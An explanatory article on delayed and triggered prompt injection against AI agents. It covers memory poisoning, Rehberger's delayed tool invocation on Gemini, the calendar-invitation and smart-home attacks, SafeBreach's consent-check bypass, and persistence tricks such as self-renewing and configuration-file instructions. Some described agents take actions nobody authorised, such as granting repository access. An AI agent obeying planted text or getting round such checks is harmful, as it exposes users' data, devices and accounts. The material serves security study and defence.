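# Triggered and delayed prompt injection in AI agents: how it works and why it is hard to detect and classify

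## What is a triggered or delayed prompt injection?

A delayed prompt injection is an attack in which an AI agent reads the attacker's text during one task and does the harm during a later one. The attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a document. The agent reads it while working for its user, finishes the task normally, and keeps the text in its conversation history or stored notes. Perhaps days later, the user asks for something unrelated and the agent acts on the text, for example by adding a stranger to a meeting or uploading a file to the wrong place. A triggered prompt injection takes effect only when a particular event occurs, such as a certain kind of request. Many of the attacks that researchers study are both delayed and triggered, so people tend to use the terms loosely, but an attack can be either one without the other.

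### Agents, context windows and memory

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it takes in, called its context window, includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached, and the user's latest message. The model can draw only on this text and on what training has fixed in its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

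An agent is a language model that carries out a request by calling tools in several steps. To call a tool, the model writes the name of a program and its inputs in an agreed format. For a calendar program, the inputs might be a title, a date and a list of guests. Ordinary software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the context window, and the model then writes its next step. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) calls everything an agent does in response to one user request an *interaction*. Several interactions that share a conversation history make up a session.

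A new session starts with an empty conversation history. Long-term memory is the usual remedy: a store outside the model that keeps facts and preferences for later sessions. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break its working into three operations. A writing step W takes the user's input U, meaning the question together with any attached document, and selects what to add to the memory bank M. The new bank is

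M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session a retrieval step R picks out the entries that seem relevant to the new input U′, and the model G generates its answer y from the input and those entries:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

In some products, including ChatGPT, the model writes to memory by calling a tool. In others, a separate program such as Mem0 monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Either way, the attached document is part of U, so text written by a stranger can influence what is stored in the memory bank.

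### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Unlike a database engine or a web browser, a language model does not treat commands and content differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The instruction and the CV enter the model's context window as one sequence of tokens. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for an interview, the model may well act on it, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'".

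Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for this kind of attack in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction into the chat. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker puts the instruction in content the application will fetch. A single web page containing the instruction can then reach everyone whose application reads it. Delayed attacks can take either route, but the indirect one matters more here because the attacker needs no access to the victim's agent.

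Models don't obey every instruction they come across. Developers train them to rank real instructions above anything in the data that merely looks like one, and the seven models that Li and colleagues tested carried out a planted instruction immediately in only 8.8% of runs on average. David C argues that this training adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. The training makes an injection less likely to succeed, but he doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely, the way programmers fixed the one in SQL.

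### An example: the calendar rule

A user asks an agent a question about a web page. An attacker has added a sentence or two to the page's text, worded like a user's request, asking the agent to remember to invite a certain account whenever it creates a calendar event. The agent answers the question correctly but also saves the instruction. A week later, the user asks it to schedule a meeting with a client. The agent checks its memory, finds what looks like a user preference, and adds the attacker's account to the guest list, which lets the attacker read the invitation.

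Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, built this attack and tested it in a simulated workspace against OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agents that people run on their own machines. They hid the rule in plain text, PDFs and images, and made parallel versions for email, shared documents and forms. Their attacker cannot query the agent, see its output or access its memory, and can only publish something and wait for a user to give it to an agent.

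The text of the calendar rule is ordinary. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a memory feature built for rules of the same form, such as "run unit tests before deploying this project". Software attaches a condition to the stored rule, compares each pending tool call with that condition, and shows the model the rule when the two match. A user who had set up such a rule would expect the agent to follow it. The calendar rule is an attack because of who wrote it, which the text alone doesn't reveal. This is why provenance, the record of where a piece of stored text came from, is important.

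The planted text can also be a false fact. Pulipaka and colleagues imagine a marketing page that gets an assistant to record that its user prefers a certain brand of drinks, which then biases every later conversation about shopping. Li and colleagues report a more harmful case from a simulated online shop. The user asks the agent to delete a discontinued product, but the details the agent has saved for it include a product number that the attacker supplied, so the agent deletes the wrong product. Planting hostile instructions or false facts in an agent's long-term memory is called *memory poisoning*.

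### The formal definition

Li and colleagues give the clearest formal definition of this kind of attack, which they call a Sleeper Attack. They number an agent's interactions and use *t* for the interaction in which the agent reads the hostile text.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | the user's request in interaction t | the question about the web page |
| s(t) | the persistent state that the agent brings into interaction t: conversation history, memory and skills (stored procedures that it reuses for a kind of task) | a memory without the rule |
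| g(t) | the agent's actions in interaction t, each paired with the observation it produced | opening the page and getting its text back |
| h(t) | the full record of the interaction: x(t), s(t) and g(t) together | all of the above |
| f | the process that updates the state after each interaction | saving the rule |
| U(h(t)) | 1 if the attacker reaches the goal during interaction t, otherwise 0 | whether the attacker's account is on a guest list |
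| k | the number of interactions from planting to harm | 1 if the meeting is the very next request |

After every interaction the state changes according to

s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t)).

This line describes any agent with a memory, attacked or not. The attack consists in getting a hostile observation into g(t). From there it is part of the record h(t), and f can carry it into s(t+1). Two conditions then define the Sleeper Attack:

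U(h(t)) = 0 and U(h(t+k)) = 1.

In a triggered or delayed prompt injection, the agent reads the attacker's text in one interaction, but the attacker's goal is met in a later one. In an immediate injection, both happen in the same interaction.

For conversation history, f appends new text, so the planted text survives without anyone deciding to keep it. For memory and skills, the text must first be selected for storage, and the attack can fail at that step. The later request x(t+k) can be innocent, as can every web page and tool result the agent fetches while serving it, because the hostile text arrives with the inherited state s(t+k). Someone who checks only the outside inputs to the second interaction therefore sees only a person arranging a meeting.

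The two conditions on U alone do not establish cause, because an agent might invite the wrong account at t+k by mistake. Li and colleagues address this by making the agent's later actions depend on the contaminated state. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes causation in its definition, which requires the later harm to stem from influence that derives from the original text. The attack still counts if the agent summarises or rewords the text when saving it, as long as the influence survives.

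U also depends on what happened in a particular run, so strictly speaking "immediate" and "delayed" describe runs rather than texts, and the same text can behave differently from one agent to the next. Huang and colleagues' planted texts caused a leak before the planting session ended in 73.9% of runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, but in 6.4% with Qwen3-Max in Claude Code.

Researchers disagree about how much must separate an agent's reading of hostile text from the harm that follows. Li and colleagues require only a later request in the same conversation, while Xie and colleagues require a new session. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) also requires a new session, and its experiments discard the earlier conversation because an agent that can still read the hostile text in its history is undergoing an ordinary injection with a long context. This is a fair distinction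 between mechanisms, since an attack through memory works only if the text is saved and later retrieved, while an attack through the conversation history requires neither step. But the broader definition covers both kinds of attack, which look much the same to the user because a harmless request is followed by an action nobody asked for.

### Delay without a trigger, and a trigger without delay

An attack is delayed if the harm comes later, and triggered if the harm comes only under some condition. The calendar rule is both and the doctored CV is neither, but attacks with just one of these properties are easy to find.

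Security researcher Johann Rehberger described a trigger without delay in *Who Am I?* (2024). He found that he could write injections for Microsoft Copilot that depended on who was using it. Willison (2024) noted that this is possible whenever the tool knows who the current user is. An attacker could email the same text to a whole company, and it would act only when one chosen person asked Copilot about it. The harm would follow in the same interaction in which Copilot read the text, so nothing would have to be stored in memory.

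An injection can be delayed without having a trigger. Xie and colleagues distinguish between stored text that the software loads into the context window by default every time and stored text that enters only when a search finds it or the agent opens the file. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to save an instruction to recommend a certain shop in all its answers, and the agent saves it in a file that loads by default. From the next session on, every answer includes the recommendation, whatever the user asks, because the attacker set no condition.

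Li and colleagues use "trigger" broadly, calling their second stage the "trigger stage" whatever sets it off. In that sense every delayed injection has a trigger, even if it is only the start of a new session. But this broad use makes it harder to tell whether the harm depends on *which* request arrives. If it does, a tester has to find the right request to see any effect, whereas otherwise any second session is enough.

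Several real designs fall between the clear cases. Rehberger also planted instructions that made Google's Gemini call a tool on the user's next message (delayed tool invocation), a condition that almost any message satisfies. Retrieval from memory can also act as the trigger, even for an instruction with no "when" or "if" in it. Many memory systems convert each entry and each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and load only the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that in such a system a planted text stays dormant as long as the user's requests are unrelated to it.

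The trigger doesn't have to involve the user, either. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) counts an agent's own internal loop and a timer as possible triggers, along with an ordinary request from the owner. It also classifies attacks on two axes: how the planted text persists, and how far the harmful act is from the planting. It lists a scheduled trigger under persistence. A scheduled job is both stored and a trigger, so the two properties are easy to conflate, even in work that tries to separate them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, defines "triggered" injection by the user action or event that sets it off, so the term includes attacks with no delay.

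### How it differs from backdoors, stored scripts and logic bombs

Three older attacks also involve something hostile that lies dormant, and writers on delayed injection borrow from all of them.

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the weights, typically by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The model behaves well until the trigger appears. Pulipaka and colleagues had research on backdoors in mind when they named their own attack "sleeper memory poisoning", and from the outside a backdoor and a poisoned memory can look identical. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, observe that it takes less technical skill and less money than a backdoor, and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. A backdoor affects everyone who uses the model, and replacing the model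 removes it. A planted memory belongs to one user's agent, and it remains after the model is replaced because the new model will read the same notes. Deleting the entry removes it, if someone finds the entry and no copy survives elsewhere. The terminology can obscure these differences, since Huang and colleagues, for example, use "backdoor" for attacks that poison an agent's memory as well as those that poison its training data.

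Xie and colleagues build on a comparison with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker posts a comment containing code on a website. The site saves the comment, and the browser of anyone who later opens the page runs the code. IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting* locates the fault in the website, which puts untrusted data into its pages without encoding it, so the browser treats the data as code. The timing closely matches that of a delayed injection, because the attack is stored first and does its damage later, when the attacker can be long gone. But the remedy for cross-site scripting doesn't work for prompt injection. A web developer can encode the comment so that the browser displays it as text and never runs it, because browsers have a firm rule for telling text from code. David C explains that language models have no equivalent. Brodt and colleagues add that script injection gives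 the same result every time, while a prompt injection may or may not work on a given run. Paraphrasing a script also stops it from running, but an agent can save a planted instruction in its own words and still follow it later.

The closest thing to a triggered injection in ordinary software is a logic bomb, which MITRE's *CWE-511* defines as code designed to disrupt a product when a certain time passes or a certain logical condition is met. Typical triggers are dates and counters. To find logic bombs, software engineers can run a program's tests and closely read any lines of code the tests never reached. They can also verify a product's integrity before installing it. Neither technique works for a delayed injection, because its condition is a sentence in a memory entry or a document. The agent program can be perfectly intact, and there is no unexecuted line of code to inspect. The condition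 is also less exact than a date check in a program, because the model has to interpret it each time. For example, the model may or may not treat "book a table for four on Friday" as creating a calendar event, so the rule may fire when the attacker didn't intend it, or fail to fire when the attacker did.

### Where the idea came from

In February 2023, the paper that introduced indirect injection also demonstrated an injection that was planted, lay dormant and was later triggered. Greshake and colleagues gave a chat application running on GPT-4 a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After they reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. Reading the notes reintroduced the injection and put the application back under the attacker's control. The payload was only a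 playful order to talk like a pirate, and a single demonstration on a home-made application doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

Rehberger applied the idea to commercial products. He noticed delayed tool calls in November 2023 while testing Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and wrote in *Google Gemini* (2024) that the idea of planting trigger commands "is not new". He was interested in it because a planted command could bypass a safeguard in a real product. Later in 2024, in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, he examined how an attacker might write to ChatGPT's memory through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. Systematic measurements came in 2026, when several groups studied much the same attack under the names Sleeper Attack, sleeper memory poisoning, cross-session stored prompt injection and delayed trigger attack.

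## How can an injected instruction wait within one conversation?

An injected instruction can wait in a conversation because the assistant rereads the conversation history each time the user sends a message. After the assistant summarises a hostile email, for example, the email's text is still in the context window at the next turn (a turn is one user message and the assistant's response), along with anything the assistant repeated from it. An attacker who expects the assistant to refuse a dangerous action while it handles the email can therefore write an instruction to act only when the user sends the next message. Rehberger's delayed tool invocation, which he demonstrated on Google's Gemini, works this way.

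### How delayed tool invocation works

On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes how an injection could make Gemini call its Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions in a single response. "Extensions" was Google's name at the time for the tools Gemini could use. The Workspace Extension, which gave Gemini access to the user's email and documents, did not run. Rehberger concluded that Google withheld sensitive tools in any turn that brought untrusted data into the conversation.

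The attack gets past this safeguard in four steps:

1. The user asks the assistant about an email, document or calendar that contains the attacker's text. The assistant reads the text, and the software withholds the sensitive tools for that turn.
2. The planted text doesn't call for a sensitive tool yet. It sets a condition on the user's next message, such as a particular word, and names an action to take when the condition is met. The assistant gives its answer, and the text stays in the conversation history.
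3. The user replies with something ordinary, such as "thanks".
4. The new turn brings in no outside content, so the software makes the sensitive tools available again. The model reads the history together with the new message, finds that the condition holds, and calls the tool.

The safeguard fails because untrusted content can still influence the model after the turn in which the assistant read it. The safeguard resets with every user message and checks for untrusted content only in what Li and colleagues call g(t), the actions and observations of the current turn. But the model chooses its next action from x(t), s(t) and g(t) together, and the conversation history in s(t) still contains what the assistant read in earlier turns.

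A block that lasted for the whole conversation would avoid this mistake, but after summarising one email from a stranger, the assistant could not open a document or add an appointment until the user started a new conversation.

In a delayed injection, the user's reply also makes the tool call look legitimate, because the call comes straight after it. In an immediate injection, the model calls a tool straight after reading a stranger's text, which is suspicious in itself.

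Some other models share Gemini's weakness. Li and colleagues built agents on seven models and tested whether a harmless request could trigger an instruction waiting in the conversation history. The agents carried out the instruction in 27.0% of runs on average, about three times the rate for immediate injections. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 74.1% for DeepSeek-R1. These agents used simulated tools and had none of a commercial product's access controls, so delay can raise the success rate even when there is no block on tools to bypass.

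### The Gemini demonstrations, 2024 to 2026

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in November 2023 and published it in 2024. In his test, he asked Gemini to retrieve an email that contained the injected instruction. His next request triggered the instruction, and Gemini used the Workspace Extension to find a document about cats in his Google Drive and copied its text into the chat.

The text appeared only on the user's screen. Google had already closed a route that could have sent it to an attacker, through the web address of an image that Gemini displayed. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another such route, or if Google added extensions that could write or post content. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but when he published, it was unclear what the company would do about it.

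By late 2024, Google had given Gemini a long-term memory and a tool that could write to it. Rehberger tested the tool and published the results in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Google's safeguard appeared to cover this tool too, so Gemini would not normally use it while processing an untrusted document.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with an injection at the top and asked for a summary. The summary was normal until near the end, where Gemini added the attacker's condition and then asked if the user wanted to hear more about Einstein. The trigger words were "yes", "sure" and "no", so either accepting or declining the offer could set off the attack. When Rehberger accepted, Gemini saved several invented facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. At that turn, the condition was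 in the conversation as part of Gemini's own earlier output, followed by the user's answer. Rehberger's explanation is that Gemini treated the planted action as a direct instruction from the user.

He reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low, and left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating is somewhat reasonable, since Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved entries whenever it uses the memory tool, and the attack only works if the user keeps talking after the summary. But Google had added a new sensitive tool and protected it with a safeguard that it already knew could be bypassed.

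*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) extended the technique to household appliances. The researchers put injections in the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to their own accounts. A real attacker would need only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings block invitations from strangers. The injected text entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events.

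Gemini's design was a further obstacle. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for devices in the home. Only the orchestrator can launch an agent, and each agent's context is private, so the calendar agent can't start the home agent even after reading a hostile invitation. But the calendar agent does pass its output to the orchestrator, and that output can include the invitation's hostile title, which then stays in the orchestrator's context. In the demonstrations, after the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights. In other versions, it joined a Zoom meeting and streamed the user's video, or opened a web page that recorded the phone's internet address and so its approximate location.

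Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a response that it asked them to include in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded every attack on video. Even so, Google gave the work high priority, a marked change from its view of the memory attack two months earlier. It introduced user confirmations for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved the classifiers used to detect malicious instructions in content. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may require confirmation. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and said that the defences stopped them.

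The fixes stopped the original technique, but a variant soon got through. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant. The injection arrived in a message notification, such as one from WhatsApp, Slack or SMS, and entered the conversation when the user asked the assistant to read out notifications. Gemini refused the old kind of planted instruction, tied to a reply of "yes" or "thanks", in every attempt. But it opened the window if it had first asked whether the user wanted the window open and the user had said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's new check compared the user's latest message with Gemini's latest output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission to use the tool.

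In the next attack, which SafeBreach calls *fake context alignment*, Gemini's output included two questions. One was about opening the window, but the user would not take it in because it was in a foreign language or the assistant did not read that part of the text aloud. The other was harmless, and the check treated the user's "yes" to it as consent to open the window. Besides opening windows and starting video calls, the attack made Gemini save a false name for the user in long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Delayed tool invocation had failed to unlock long-term memory or scheduled tasks in the calendar research, and SafeBreach suspected that Google guarded these features with a stricter check.

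SafeBreach reported the new attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google supplied its statement on the calendar attacks. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with both the injections and the delayed tool calls. SafeBreach relays this confirmation but describes no retest of its own, so it is hard to judge from outside whether the fix has held. Google's earlier checks are a reason for caution. The first ignored everything before the current turn. The later one, if SafeBreach inferred it correctly, also covered the previous exchange, but the attacker could write Gemini's half of it.

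### Why fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the next request

Some agents use a stricter design than a temporary block on tools, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls plan-then-execute. The agent lists its tool calls from the user's request before it processes any untrusted data, and it can't change the list afterwards. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't add a third call.

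According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), designs of this kind eliminate any opportunity for an injection to influence the agent's choice of actions. This is true within a single request, but the agent makes a new plan for the next one. If the planner can see the conversation history, it reads the hostile calendar entry before making that plan. When the user says "thanks", the planner may produce a plan that opens the windows, and the rest of the system will carry it out exactly.

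The plan-then-execute guarantee depends on a condition stated in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026): a trusted planner must fix the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A planner that receives the history of a contaminated conversation doesn't meet this condition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute does not protect against an injection in the user's own prompt. By the second turn, the history poses much the same problem, because the planner reads it along with the request.

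In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains a malicious instruction, which can change Tuesday's plan if the planner sees it (a *delayed planning attack*). The invoice also contains the attacker's bank account number, so the payment can go to the attacker even if the planner never reads the invoice and its plan is exactly what the user wanted. Girrens and Wang call this a *delayed execution attack*.

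Girrens and Wang's experiment found only a small effect from letting the planner see earlier results. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in the data agents read, and split each into a conversation of two to five requests. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 nano and planned before acting. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs when later planners could see values stored from earlier requests, and in 0.3% when they could see only descriptions of those values, a difference of a few runs. They used an existing AgentDojo attack that they consider a weak probe of delayed injection, and they recommend that future tests use attacks designed to persist. The argument that access to the history exposes a planner is based on how these systems work, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often text written to wait would succeed against one.

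A planner can avoid the problem by ignoring the history altogether. *PlanGuard* (2026) adds a separate planner P that receives only the user's instruction I and the tool definitions T. It produces a reference set of actions,

S_ref = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, a_k}, with k ≥ 0,

and the system compares each action that the main agent attempts with this set. If the instruction is just "thanks", the set should be empty, so an attempt to open a window would stand out. But a planner that sees only the latest message can't tell which invoice the user means by "the invoice we discussed yesterday", or what a plain "yes" agrees to. People talk this way all the time, so a useful assistant has to carry something over from one turn to the next. Girrens and Wang's compromise is to show the planner a description of each stored result, written without sight of the result itself, and to withhold the contents.

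### Does the user have to cooperate?

Delayed tool invocation works only if the victim brings content containing the injected instruction into a conversation, continues the conversation afterwards and says something that triggers the instruction.

The trigger can be something the user is likely to say anyway. In the 2024 email test, any further request was enough, and the memory attack worked with either "yes" or "no" after a question chosen to elicit one of them. The triggers for the household appliances included "thanks", "sure" and "great". For an attack that deleted a calendar event, Nassi and colleagues set the condition to any English word longer than two characters. Voice assistants make the attack easier. SafeBreach points out that Gemini opens the microphone whenever it asks a question, so the planted text can make it ask for the reply the attack needs, perhaps from someone who is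 driving and can't look at the screen.

It is less certain that users will continue the conversation, because none of these demonstrations measured what ordinary users do. Nassi and colleagues rate nearly all their attacks "very likely", but the rating is an average of six scores, only one of which concerns what the user has to do. The other five cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time, and how often the attacker gets an opportunity, so the scale mostly measures how easily someone could attempt an attack. Their phishing attack scores zero on the user item, because the victim must hand over personal details, yet its overall rating is still "likely". Rehberger's post also gives no usage data to support Google's rating of "low likelihood".

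An instruction that exists only in one conversation can't affect a user who reads the summary and then abandons that conversation. But Nassi and colleagues note that an attacker can send the same invitation to more people with almost no extra effort, so the attack could succeed even if most of them never reply.

A confirmation prompt matters more than the choice of trigger words, as long as the user understands what they are approving. Rehberger recommends that once untrusted data has entered a conversation, the assistant should ask for confirmation before every sensitive tool call, which would extend the protection past the turn in which the data arrived. Someone who says "thanks" and then sees a request to open the windows has a good chance of realising that something is wrong. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the user may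 still click through.

The voice attack worked even on an attentive user because the user never took in the question about the window. The assistant asked for consent in the conversation, where an attacker could influence both the wording of the question and how much of it the user heard. A separate dialog box would be harder to fake if ordinary software generated it from the pending tool call, because it would show that the call involved the window regardless of what the model said.

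A model that stops to ask the user a question may still be following an injected instruction. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which disrupted a test designed for immediate action, and suggests that training models to seek confirmation could be an effective defence. But Li and colleagues also tested planted instructions that make the agent ask the user for a missing detail and then use the answer in the attack. These succeeded in 0.5% of runs when they were meant to take effect immediately, but in 25.7% when they waited in the conversation history. Another language model played the user and supplied the information, which a real person might refuse to do.

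An agent's question may give the user little sense of how the agent will use the answer. In one run, the agent had saved the planted text in a skill. When the simulated user asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user answered both questions accurately but never agreed to share the repository. The agent then gave the collaborator access to it and listed the coffee shops.

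## How does an injected instruction survive into later sessions, and what sets it off?

An injected instruction survives into later sessions only if it gets into something the agent stores, because each new session starts with an empty conversation history. The attacker then needs four things to happen. The agent, or a program attached to it, writes the text to memory. The text stays there while other entries come and go. A later session loads it into the context window, and the model acts on it. The probability of harm in a later session is therefore

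P(harm) = P(written) × P(kept | written) × P(recalled | kept) × P(acted on | recalled),

where the bar means "given that".

The attack can often succeed at one step and fail at the next. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction per run in agents built on GPT-5.6-Luna and tested five memory systems. One system, Graphiti, stored at least part of the instruction in 98% of runs. But it returned the instruction in only 33% of later sessions, and the agent carried it out in 23% of those, so the attack succeeded in just under 8% of later sessions.

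### How the text gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory, based on what starts the write and what determines its content. The table adds a fifth channel that the paper leaves out, a separate memory manager such as Mem0, which is the setup Yang and colleagues tested.

| Route into memory | What starts the write | What determines the content |
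|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | a request to remember something | the request |
| Standing policy | anything the agent reads during a task | the model's judgement of what the developer's instructions tell it to keep |
| Compaction | a full context window, or the end of a session | a summary written by the model |
| Experience turned into procedure | a new kind of task, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | the model's judgement of which steps are worth reusing |
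| Separate memory manager | the end of a session | the manager's own extraction and rewriting |

For the first two routes, the model typically saves text by calling a memory tool, and the simplest attack is to ask it to do so. In the calendar example, the web page contains a request to remember something, and the model mistakes it for a request from the user. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this mistake in Claude Code, which saved 83% of planted rules when they read like the user's words and about half when they didn't. OpenClaw saved about two-thirds in both cases.

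An attacker can also delay the save. Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored the attacker's text in 18% of cases when the text asked for this outright, and in 68% when the text told the agent to save it the next time the user agreed to something. This is another use of delayed tool invocation, here to carry an instruction from one conversation into all later ones.

Under a standing policy to save certain information, injected text doesn't need to contain a request. OpenClaw's developers told the model to save relevant or important information, and a false fact can easily fit that description. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide describes re-entering a password at a certain web address as standard procedure. An agent that saves this as network policy may later send its user to the attacker's site. OpenClaw saved false facts of this kind in 8% of cases, while HERMES,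 an agent from Nous Research with a more permissive policy, saved them in 65%. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software and its prompts. In many of the tests, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as untrusted data, so an agent that finds such text on its own may behave differently.

An agent compacts its history to save space by having the model summarise whatever is in the context window, usually with no instruction to treat a stranger's text differently from the user's. Attackers can exploit this by repeating a claim, since the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. They can also make compaction happen sooner by supplying long content that fills the available space. HERMES compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, or roughly 350 words, which a single web page can easily exceed. Once the summary drops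 the source of a claim, a later reader can't tell that it came from a stranger.

Some agents also turn past work into skills. HERMES may save the steps of a task it has just finished as a skill, including any step that hostile content introduced. It revises its skills as it uses them, and it treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps can come to depend on the hostile one, which makes it harder to remove. OpenClaw did not create skills this way in their tests.

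A memory manager can save an injected instruction even if the agent ignores it. In *MemoryDojo*, the manager receives a record of each session that includes the user's request, the agent's messages and everything its tools returned. Four of the five memory systems stored at least a fragment of the planted instruction in about 98% of runs, although the agent obeyed it during the planting session in only about a quarter of them. The fifth, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from the session and stored the instruction in 61% of runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extraction loses some of the detail.

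### How the text stays in memory

The simplest kind of memory is a sliding window, which holds the most recent text up to a fixed length and discards the oldest. *Zombie Agents* describes it with the formula

M(j+1) = Truncate(M(j) ⊕ C(j), L),

where M(j) is the memory before session j, C(j) is the record of that session, ⊕ joins the two, and L is the maximum length. An ordinary injection lasts only until newer text pushes it out.

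The attack in *Zombie Agents* gets around this by telling the agent to reopen the attacker's page before every action. Each visit adds a fresh copy of the instruction to the most recent part of the context window. *Zombie Agents* tested the attack on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, giving the agent three tasks that led it to the hostile page, followed by 20 unrelated tasks, and averaging the results over three runs. Instructions injected with four standard techniques disappeared from memory soon after the window filled up, while the self-renewing instruction was present at every step. But anyone who reads the log of the agent's tool calls could notice the attack, because the agent keeps opening a page unrelated to the user's request.

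A memory database can keep entries much longer because new ones don't automatically replace old ones. The agent may still summarise entries, merge new details into them or delete older ones, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that these changes affect how likely an agent is to recall a planted entry.

The planted text can also spread to new entries. If the agent recalls a planted instruction and follows it, the record of that session describes the hostile action, and the memory system may save the action as something the agent normally does. Yang and colleagues found this with all five systems, even though their software left recalled memories out of the record to prevent direct copying. Depending on the system, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that recalled planted text recalled at least one entry created or altered after the planting session. Deleting the original entry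 would not have cleaned up these later changes. The extra copies may make the instruction more persuasive, because several matching entries can look like an established practice.

### Memory that loads every time, and memory that a search must find

Some agents load stored text at the start of every session. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so a planted entry is in the context window whatever the user asks. OpenClaw's memory stays outside the context window until the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues tried to plant entries in both agents' memories, then asked a question on a related subject in a new session. The entries that had made it into memory influenced HERMES in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 17%.

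Brodt and colleagues call these two kinds of persistence retrieval-independent and retrieval-dependent. The retrieval-independent kind guarantees that the model will read the hostile text, but the model doesn't always follow it, since about a third of the planted entries had no effect on HERMES. Brodt and colleagues write that this kind guarantees that the text becomes active again, which is true only if "active" means that the model reads it.

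An agent can have both memory that it loads at startup and memory that it has to search. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes AgentWorm, an attack in which a single message gets OpenClaw to write instructions into a configuration file that it reads whenever it starts. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence. An attacker who gets instructions into this file doesn't need OpenClaw to search its memory.

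When an agent does search its memory, the system usually compares the list of numbers for each entry (its vector) with the one for the user's request. A common measure of how close they are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|).

Here q is the request, m is a stored entry, q · m is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the vectors. When the vectors contain no negative numbers, a score near 1 means the request and the entry concern much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

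*Zombie Agents* gives the example of an instruction that an agent saves while shopping and fails to recall during a flight search. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns shopping, travel and scheduling. (Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more, and they rarely have such neat meanings.) The flight search is (1, 8, 2), and a later request to order running shoes is (9, 1, 1). The memory contains four entries:

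| Stored entry | Vector | Similarity to the flight search | Similarity to the shoe order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: always buy from a certain shop | (8, 1, 2) | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| The user usually flies from Manchester | (2, 8, 1) | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| The user prefers an aisle seat | (0, 9, 1) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| The user works from home on Fridays | (1, 2, 8) | 0.48 | 0.25 |

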